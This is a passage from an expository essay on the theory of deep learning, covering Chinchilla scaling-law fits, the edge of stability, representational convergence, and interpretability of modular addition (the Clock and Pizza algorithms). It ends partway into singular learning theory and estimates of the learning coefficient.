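The two versions imply different ways to split a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 constants give about 70 tokens per parameter and the 2024 constants about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself raises the third term by about 13% at 100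 billion tokens. These mistakes undermine the practical advice less than they undermine the constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues also reached that advice by two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the advice robust to changes in the details of the analysis.

Both sets of constants are now outdated. Each describes one family of models and one collection of text, and researchers fit new constants for each training recipe. Some recent forecasts have been very accurate. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of language models trained with the same recipe. The team fitted a scaling law to the small models and registered a forecast in advance for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast took 300 times less computation than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Scaling laws can also make accurate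 predictions outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports one for networks trained on particle-physics data. It predicted the loss of five larger models, trained with up to 113 times the computation of any run used for the fit, with a maximum error of 0.66%.

Forecasts from scaling laws can also be inaccurate. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The Marin team's forecast of the loss was off by 0.018 on average, but a Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. The second error is almost six times the predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, although the losses are on different texts.

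In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found that the data often leave the constants of a scaling law undetermined. For each of four published collections of training runs, they searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. The resulting fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation they predicted a model would need to reach a given loss. Better optimisation narrows this range but may not eliminate it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed by a factor of about 75 when extrapolated to 300 times the training range.

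The factors are so large because the loss falls very slowly as computation grows. With the 2024 constants and the best split between model size and data, the part of the loss above E is proportional to computation to the power −0.18, so halving it takes about 49 times as much computation. Lowering Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.02, or 1%, would take about twice the computation. A small error in forecasting the loss can therefore mean a large error in estimating the computation needed.

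The formula may also be wrong in places. Because it adds separate terms for size and data, it predicts that a bigger network always does better on the same data, so it cannot describe overfitting. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes an alternative formula for cases where data is scarce, and this formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact. On one large collection of runs, it cut the error for bigger models by about two thirds but hardly improved the most distant extrapolation. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, finds that the choice of formula, training set-up and curve-fitting method can significantly change a study's conclusions. All of these formulas take their constants from measurements, and none explains the constants' values.

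### Which abilities appear

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, but people who use the model care mostly about what it can do. A smooth fall in the loss can accompany a sudden improvement on a test. Suppose that an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then 0.9, the loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.36 and then 0.11, while the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then 35%.

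Marin reports that the Delphi models' scores on standard benchmarks stay close to chance below about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, even though the probabilities behind the answers improve smoothly. To forecast the scores, the team first predicts a loss-like measure from the amount of computation, then converts it into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other models.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests this procedure and finds that the predicted accuracy is very sensitive to small errors in the predicted loss. The curve fits well if there are reference models that are already better at the task than the model in question. Because this requires models that already have the ability, the method cannot predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

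Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, point out that a clean trend on a mixed test set is an average over groups of text whose trends may differ, and they measure how the gaps between groups change with scale. Loss has a more basic limitation for a theorist who wants to know what is inside a network. A lower loss shows that the model has learned more about text, but not whether it has learned more grammar or more chemistry, for example.

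### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the route that training takes, and here theorists can derive the number that the measurements show. Take a single parameter θ with the loss

L(θ) = ½hθ²

The constant h is the curvature, which says how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is hθ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces θ with θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ. The parameter shrinks towards the minimum at zero if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means h < 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200:

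| Curvature | Factor per step | θ after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

Above the threshold, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. The loss of the neuron wx + b has a curvature of 10 in the direction of training, so training fails above a learning rate of 0.2.

A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction. The largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss were quadratic, training would diverge once the sharpness exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

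Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cohen and others (2021) trained networks of three architectures on CIFAR-10 images at several learning rates, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness rose gradually until it reached 2/η, which Cohen and others called progressive sharpening. It then stayed at or just above that level, and training did not break down. They named this behavior the edge of stability. The plateau would be at 200 for a learning rate η of 0.01 and at 100 for 0.02.

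A small example shows how a network can stay at the edge of stability, where the curvature is about 2/η. Let the loss be ½hx², with both x and h as trainable parameters. The gradient with respect to h is ½x², so each step lowers h by ηx²/2. At η = 0.01 and h = 210, x changes sign at every step and grows in size by about 10%. While x is small, h hardly changes. Once x reaches a size of 20, a step lowers h by 2. After h drops below 200, the oscillations shrink. This correction cannot happen with a purely quadratic loss, because its curvature is fixed. Damian and others (2022) showed that the third derivatives of the loss have this effect in a much more general setting, and that it counteracts progressive sharpening.

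Cohen and others (2025) used this to describe the whole course of training. They separated the weights' swings from their average path and derived an equation for that path, in which the learning rate affects the strength of the curvature penalty mentioned in the previous section. The predicted paths closely match the measured ones for several optimisers and realistic networks. The equation explains much of what the learning rate does, as long as every step uses the whole training set.

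The 2025 account does not explain why the sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks. For the strong mode of the two-layer network in the previous section, the largest curvature starts at about 4, dips halfway, and ends at 8 because both weights have grown and each multiplies the effect of the other. Nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks. The account also doesn't yet fully cover training on small random batches with adaptive optimisers, which is how engineers train language models. Simon and colleagues add that it is unclear how the pressure towards flatter regions changes the features a network learns, or why it sometimes improves generalisation. So a theorist can predict where the sharpness of many different networks will settle without knowing what those networks have learned.

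### Do different networks learn the same representations?

Some measurements do concern what networks learn. Simon and colleagues describe image generators of different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also cite many studies that found similar internal representations in networks with different starting weights, widths, architectures or training tasks. Huh and others (2024) found that the better a language model was at its task, the more its representations resembled those of vision models, and that this effect was stronger for larger vision models. This suggests that networks may be converging on one universal representation, which Huh and others call "Platonic".

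Whether two representations count as similar depends on the measure. Because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, researchers usually compare how each network arranges the same inputs relative to one another. Imagine two networks that place six words along a line:

| | cat | dog | car | lorry | oak | pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 10 | 11 |

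Each word has the same nearest neighbor in both networks. But the first network places animals near vehicles and the second places them near trees, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is about −0.09. A researcher could therefore report complete agreement or none, depending on whether they compared nearest neighbors or distances.

Real measurements have a similar problem. Gröger and others (2026) found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the similarity measure. The convergence may still be real, because networks could agree on some aspects of the data and differ on others. But the claim that networks learn the same representation is incomplete until someone specifies what has to be the same. A comprehensive theory that predicts internal representations would also need to specify this, and Simon and colleagues list the choice of measure among their open problems.

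Networks may converge for several reasons. The law of large numbers is enough to make wide networks with random features alike. Theorists have proved that training deep linear networks on small batches favours similar solutions. For more realistic networks, recent evidence suggests that convergence comes from structure shared by different data sets.

### Is the missing theory one of data?

If networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, theorists might do better to study the data, and some researchers think the missing theory lies there. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues is good evidence for part of this view. Their networks generalised when trained on true labels but not on random ones, although the architecture, loss and training rule were the same. A theory that considers only those three would have to predict the same result in both cases.

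A related result, the no-free-lunch theorem that Wolpert published in 1996, applies to every possible learner. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations of two binary inputs. A learner sees the right answers for three combinations and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible rules. For any three answers, exactly two rules fit, and they disagree about the fourth, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 rules. A learner that guesses the label it has seen more often does no better on average than one that guesses the label it has seen less often.

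This average gives every rule the same weight. Almost all possible rules for labelling photographs have no pattern, and nobody needs a network that learns them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that networks cannot generalise on real data, or that a theory of how they do so is impossible. It also doesn't show that the data alone explain generalisation. If the only rules that occur in practice are "always 0" and "always 1", the learner that guesses the more common label is always right and the other is always wrong. Both learners get the same data, so the difference in their accuracy comes from their inductive biases.

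Two commentators argued about this online after Simon and colleagues published their paper. One found the existing theory of learning impressive, but thought its failure to connect with the largest language models suggested that people were looking in the wrong place. This commentator argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that a model can generalise only because its original training data and its later tasks share structure. The other replied that the theorem equally requires a suitable learner, since a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data. They also asked why a theory of data would be more useful than the theory of learning had been, and why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

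The critic is right about the theorem, but the advocate of data gave a good example of what is missing. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows a principled way to work that out from the loss functions for the three tasks alone. Predicting emergent misalignment would have involved the same difficulty, because a theory would have had to establish in advance how close insecure code is to harmful advice. Simon and colleagues respond to the dispute by calling for both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. They already know of some structure that many data sets share. For instance, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and images and sounds have similar patterns at several scales.

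### Deriving a scaling exponent from text

Scaling laws can test how much the study of data can explain. Theorists have tried to explain the exponents by the number of dimensions along which the data vary, by superposition, and by a power-law distribution of discrete skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim the first theory that quantitatively predicts an exponent for modern language models trained on natural language. The theory covers the case where only the amount of data limits the model, and requires two measurements.

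The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. Cagnetta and colleagues count how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance, compare the counts with those expected by chance, and find that the connection weakens roughly as n^(−κ). (They call this exponent β, but it is unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula.) The second is how much earlier context helps. An ideal predictor that sees the last n tokens is still uncertain about the next one, and the part of that uncertainty that longer context could remove falls as n^(−γ).

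The prediction follows in three steps:

1. A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2) in its pair counts. A connection at distance n stands out from the noise only if n^(−κ) is larger than that, so the model can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2κ)).
2. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, the loss it could still remove is whatever longer context would have provided, which is n^(−γ) at the limit.
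3. Putting the limit into this expression gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2κ)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.325/1.76 = 0.185. With ten times as much training text, the model should be able to use context about 3.7 times as long, and its reducible loss should fall by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and κ = 0.94 give a predicted exponent of 0.141.

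Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on samples of different sizes from both collections, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The measured curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range where the researchers expected the theory to apply. They also measured the loss separately for each context length. These curves look very different, but they nearly coincide after rescaling by the amounts the theory specifies. This second result is a more demanding test, because many theories could produce one correct exponent by luck.

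The theory fits no constants to the learning curves, but it depends on some choices. Counting every long context in a text is impossible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For the Wikipedia articles, the connection between tokens weakens with distance in two stages, and they used only the first, up to a distance of about 32 tokens. In all of these experiments the usable context was a few tens of tokens long, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory also leaves out the other constants in a scaling law, including the exponent for model size.

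The second step of the derivation is an assumption about the network, so it bears on the dispute about data. Cagnetta and colleagues supported this assumption with measurements showing that the models improve faster within the usable context than the context grows. They expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail this condition and to have much worse exponents on the same text. Two statistics of the text are therefore enough to predict the exponent only for a class of learners that includes transformers, and nobody has yet derived which learners belong to that class.

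Other findings suggest that scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Barkeshli and others (2026), who observed scaling laws in networks trained on random walks through graphs, although these data contain no explicit power law. They also cite Liu and others (2025), who found that superposition alone can produce a scaling law. Several mechanisms could produce scaling laws in different conditions. Simon and colleagues count the result on language as progress, but say that no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

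## Whether either theory needs the other

Cagnetta and colleagues could predict how quickly a language model's loss falls without knowing which parts of the model use longer context. Simon and colleagues assign the study of the loss to learning mechanics and the study of the parts to mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, which connects physics with the psychology of a model's behaviour. In their view, interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies on human judgement, while learning mechanics will be quantitative but too low-level to determine what anything in a network means. They therefore want theorists to explain how mechanisms form during training, and interpretability researchers to find phenomena worth explaining. In the Imbue interview, Simon said there was "no dogmatic reason" to expect a physics of deep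 learning rather than a pharmacology. He meant the label "physics" to describe where the questions had led.

The comparison with physics is a little misleading. Biologists rely on physics to know what a cell is made of and which laws it obeys from one moment to the next. For a trained network, the equivalent is the arithmetic of its weights and activations, which anyone with the model file already has. A theory of training explains where the weights came from, so it is more like the theory of evolution, a comparison Simon and colleagues also make. It is less obvious that describing a mechanism correctly requires knowing its history. The best case for testing this is a small network that adds numbers, because researchers have studied both how it trains and the mechanism it learns.

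### Addition modulo 113: reading the finished weights

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

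Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds a and b. It uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, each of which defines a value w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
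3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since c is fixed for each output, this is just a weighted sum of the two results from step 2.
4. The network adds up these scores over all its frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The wrapping takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle by a whole number of full circles. The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. This network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

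| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Too high by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Too high by 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores almost as well as the correct one, but the other frequencies rule it out.

Evidence for this account comes from several parts of the network. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, only six have a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later layers make significant use of five of them. The map from the last hidden neurons to the outputs consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The activations along these directions match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which account for 93% to 98% of their variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons,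 a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's activity.

Periodic patterns could still be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs sharply increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 (ln 113) from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

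None of this evidence depends on how the network got its weights, so we can describe a circuit correctly without knowing how it formed. The same description would be correct if an engineer had typed in the same weights by hand.

The description did help to explain the training, though. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of the run, first with only the five frequencies present and then with only those five removed. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, but its loss on the other pairs hardly moved. That loss dropped only afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement therefore followed thousands of steps of steady progress that the usual curves do not show. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not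 grok. However, both measurements require the final frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only after training, and they acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will come.

### Why training produces waves

The network could have solved the task without sines and cosines. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why a simpler network uses them. That network has one hidden layer, no attention, and neurons that square their input instead of using a ReLU. Squaring is convenient because (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² contains the product cos(wa)cos(wb) that the trigonometric identity requires.

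Their argument concerns the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong one, on the pair where this gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights can widen the gap, so margins should be compared between networks whose weights have the same total size. Wei and others had already proved that if training includes a very weak penalty on large weights, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a network with the largest margin and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, where p is the modulus, every neuron uses exactly one frequency and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. Other weights answer every pair correctly without this structure, but their margin is smaller. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 71, the margin and the weights approached the predicted ones.

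This explains the single-frequency neurons, but not the number of frequencies. For p = 113, the theorem requires 448 neurons and all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer used five. The two results are consistent because the transformer has a different architecture and was trained on only part of the data. The theorem also describes the best solution without showing that gradient descent finds it.

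Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied the route instead. They consider two-layer networks that start with tiny weights, whose loss falls in steps, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning that they are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards whatever pattern best matches the network's remaining error. Kunin and colleagues call the strength of this match the neuron's utility, U. For squaring neurons, the size s of a neuron that has found its pattern then grows as

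ds/dt = 3Us²

in suitable units of time. Take two neurons of size 0.01, one with a utility of 1 and the other with a utility of 0.5. By the time the first reaches a size of 1, the second has only reached 0.02. The first neuron therefore becomes active practically alone. It reduces the loss and changes the remaining error, and the process starts again for the others. Applied to modular addition, the method predicts that the network learns frequencies in order of the size of their coefficients, largest first. Kunin and colleagues have proved that this picture matches gradient descent exactly only for a simpler class of networks, but it agrees with their experiments on several architectures.

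*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended the result from modular addition to any finite group. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, where the order matters. Each group has its own equivalent of frequencies, called irreducible representations. Marchetti and colleagues proved that two-layer networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn these one at a time, in an order determined by how the inputs encode the group's elements. To combine a sequence of 20 elements at once, a two-layer network needs on the order of 2²⁰ neurons, or about a million. A deeper network needs about five layers, because it can combine neighbouring pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains.

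The usual set-up, which Nanda and colleagues also use, encodes each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. All frequencies are equally strong in such a list, so the encoding doesn't determine which ones the network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to the starting values. In a two-layer network, each neuron begins with a mixture of frequencies, and the one that comes to dominate depends on its initial size and on how well its phases line up. If the same is true of the transformer, then it learned frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 because of the starting values in that run. A theorist could predict that the network would use a few frequencies, but not which ones.

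Researchers still dispute whether these derivations are complete. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that an earlier analysis assumes from the start that waves are the right description, because it begins by breaking the weights into waves. Training does not have to find waves just because they can represent addition. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, and claims that its method can also predict, before training, the structure that networks form on other tasks.

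### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) shows that a modest change to the network can produce a different algorithm. The paper calls the method described above the Clock. It requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention. With attention fixed so that it no longer depended on the input, the embeddings still formed circles, but the network used them differently.

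Zhong and colleagues call this second algorithm the Pizza, and an ordinary clock face is enough to show how it works. The network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 + 3, this point lies in the direction of 2. For 12 + 4 it lies in the same direction, and for 7 + 9 in the opposite one. All three sums equal 4, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The network only needs absolute values to find the line, and two ReLUs can compute those, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 5 + 11 and 6 + 12 have different sums but the same midpoint. In general, the Pizza's score for an answer c is

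|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Several circles with different frequencies cover each other's weak spots. In one network trained on addition modulo 59, a single circle gave 32.8% correct answers and three gave 91.4%. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

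Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously and found a sharp switch from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Test accuracy could not have revealed the switch, because every network they compared got every test pair right. The circular embeddings alone would not have revealed it either.

Even these two algorithms do not cover most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

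Clock and Pizza both use waves, so a proof that training produces waves does not show which of the two will emerge. The networks in the proofs of Morwani, Kunin and Marchetti have no attention, so those results could not have predicted that the strength of attention would affect which one a network learns. Zhong and colleagues' explanation, that the network relies on whichever component is more capable, is informal. A comprehensive theory would have to derive the attention strength at which networks switch between the two.

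### What each side could not have supplied

Nanda and colleagues identified the algorithm that one particular network uses, including its five frequencies. If those frequencies depend on the random starting values, no theory of training could have predicted them from the set-up alone. The derivations show why unrelated runs end up with the same kind of feature, which nobody can learn by analyzing one more network. They also predict results for networks that nobody has trained, such as the order of learning under a different encoding.

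The theorists relied on interpretability research to find something to explain. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain what Nanda and colleagues had observed, and Simon and colleagues list Fourier features among the discoveries that stimulated work in learning mechanics. But theory does not strictly require interpretability. Saxe and colleagues calculated which patterns a linear network learns, and in what order, without anyone having reverse-engineered such a network first. Theorists can study quantities like the final loss or the sharpness without knowing a network's mechanisms. They need to know the mechanisms mainly when there are too many possible internal structures to guess the right one.

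A theory of training can also help interpretability. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses found all frequencies mixed together, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mixture comes from listing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from the power 0. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. With the numbers in this order, the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies, and the algorithm turns out to be addition again. A theory of training gives a reason to try this order. If each number is input as a list of zeros with a single 1, the inputs contain no information about which number is larger. Multiplying nonzero numbers is then the same task as adding exponents,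 with the numbers relabeled, so training should produce the same features for both.

Induction heads in language models are a less complete example. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head helps to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Interpretability researchers discovered these heads and studied how they form, and Simon and colleagues cite several theoretical papers that the discovery prompted. But a theorist can write down the whole addition table and cannot write down all of English, so deriving induction heads for simplified data is a smaller achievement than deriving the mechanism for modular addition. Induction heads are also simple enough that researchers can describe and test them without such a derivation.

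### The argument from development

Some researchers think that describing a trained network is not enough without an account of how training shaped it. Biologists say that "nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution". Simon and colleagues, echoing a 2022 argument by Saphra, hope that learning mechanics can play the role for the insides of networks that evolution plays for biology.

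The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely had six circles in its embedding. Three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three reached only 16.7% on their own and had little influence on the answers. Examining only the finished network can show that these weaker circles exist and hardly matter, but not why they are there. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to compensate for weaknesses in the first three, and that weight decay later made them nearly irrelevant. They did not test this, but an explanation of this kind has to come from the network's training history.

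Making sense of a mechanism takes more than describing it correctly, but a correct description doesn't require knowing how the mechanism arose. William Harvey correctly described the circulation of the blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. An auditor can likewise look for a dangerous circuit in a particular model without knowing how training produced it. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions. The pragmatic camp can often do its work without knowing how a mechanism arose.

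Saphra's side has a better case when researchers generalise. Researchers can check in the weights whether one network uses the Clock, but the claim that transformers add by using the Clock is about what training produces, and a slightly different attention mechanism is enough to make it false. They can find where such a claim holds by training hundreds of networks, as Zhong and colleagues did, but that is too expensive for large language models. For those, they would need a theory to tell which findings carry over from one model to the next.

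### The dispute over toy models

The critic of Simon and colleagues' paper who pointed out that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data also doubts that interpretability has gained much from this kind of theory. In the critic's view, the toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. Their mathematics is far less sophisticated, but they led to variants of the sparse autoencoder that at least one leading laboratory uses in production. Learning mechanics, by contrast, has mostly explained phenomena that were already known. Even µP, its best practical result, largely follows from a simple model of a linear network.

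Modular addition supports the complaint about timing. Nanda and colleagues found the waves first, and the derivations followed over the next three years. But the comparison is a weaker argument against theory than it looks, because Elhage and colleagues used their toy model to find which arrangement of features gives the lowest loss, and Morwani and colleagues ask much the same question about addition. Simon and colleagues also count solvable toy settings as the first of their five lines of evidence, so they can count the success of toy models as evidence for their own side.

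The remaining disagreement is over whether following training step by step explains anything that the final solution doesn't. In the addition task it does, because the largest-margin solution contains every frequency, while an account of training can explain why a network settles on a few. There is much less evidence for language models. Simon and colleagues mention methods based on the neural tangent kernel that trace a model's output back to the training examples responsible for it, which is useful but doesn't identify a mechanism.

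The critic's objection would be much weaker if a theorist predicted a mechanism and interpretability researchers then found it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) presents its results as exact, falsifiable predictions about a network's internal organisation. These predictions concern small networks that combine the elements of a group, where theorists already had good reason to expect something like waves.

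## Two proposals that connect internal structure to behaviour

Theorists have so far derived mechanisms only for simple tasks such as modular addition. Researchers in two programmes are looking for links between a network's weights and its behaviour that hold for any task. Singular learning theory uses the shape of the loss around a solution to predict which solutions a learner will favour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a network's weights to calculate how often the network produces a given behaviour, even one too rare to turn up in tests.

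### Many weights, one function

Networks with very different weights can compute the same function. In the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the output depends only on the product of the weights a and b, so the pairs (2, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4) all multiply the input by 4. In a ReLU network, you can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

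Statisticians call a model with this kind of redundancy singular. Classical statistics assumes that enough data will determine every parameter, so many of its results do not apply to networks. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to build a theory that does. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ (lambda). As ε approaches zero, the volume of the region of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a small λ means that a relatively large region of weights is nearly as good as the best.

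Two losses with two weights each show the difference. The loss w₁² + w₂² is zero only if both weights are zero. The region where it is below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero if either weight is zero. Apart from a factor of ½, it is the loss of the two-layer linear network when the correct output is zero. Here the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

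4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The logarithm grows too slowly to affect the exponent, so λ = ½.

| ε | Share of the square where w₁² + w₂² < ε | Share where w₁²w₂² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

A model whose d parameters are all determined by the data has λ = d/2, or ½ per parameter. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a direction in parameter space contributes only ¼ if the loss rises as the fourth power along it, and nothing if the loss does not change. λ is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, and for a network it can be far below half the number of weights.

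### A switch between solutions

The theory's main prediction concerns a Bayesian learner, which does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior distribution over all possible weights and multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss on them. To find out how much probability a region ends up with, note that n examples can hardly distinguish between weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of weights that close to the region's best solution is about (1/n)^λ. The region's total is then about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this total is called the free energy:

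F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. The first term rewards a good fit and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalises complexity but grows much more slowly, so a complex solution with a lower loss must eventually win. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.2 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.1 and λ = 60:

| Examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | Favoured |
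|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 269 | 514 | Simple |
| 4,000 | 883 | 898 | Simple |
| 5,000 | 1,085 | 1,011 | Complex |
| 10,000 | 2,092 | 1,553 | Complex |

The odds shift abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one at about 4,170 examples. They favour the simple solution by over a million to one at 4,000 examples, and the complex one by over a million to one at 4,350. Each solution's loss stays the same throughout.

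If two solutions fit equally well, which one is favoured depends only on λ, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as the principle of internal model selection. If the first solution has λ = 10 and the second has λ = 12, the odds after 10,000 examples are 10,000² to one, or a hundred million to one, in favour of the first. This could matter for grokking, where a memorised solution and a general one both fit the training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) analyses grokking as a selection between such solutions.

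### Measuring λ in language models

Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others at the research organisation Timaeus use this theory for developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. They have to estimate λ, because exact values are known only for special cases. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper limits on λ at some of the solutions.

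The usual estimate, due to Lau and others, starts from the trained weights and draws random settings near them, with a preference for low loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates λ to how far a network can be compressed, gives the formula. In its simplest form, it is

estimated λ = n × (average loss of the draws − loss of the trained weights)

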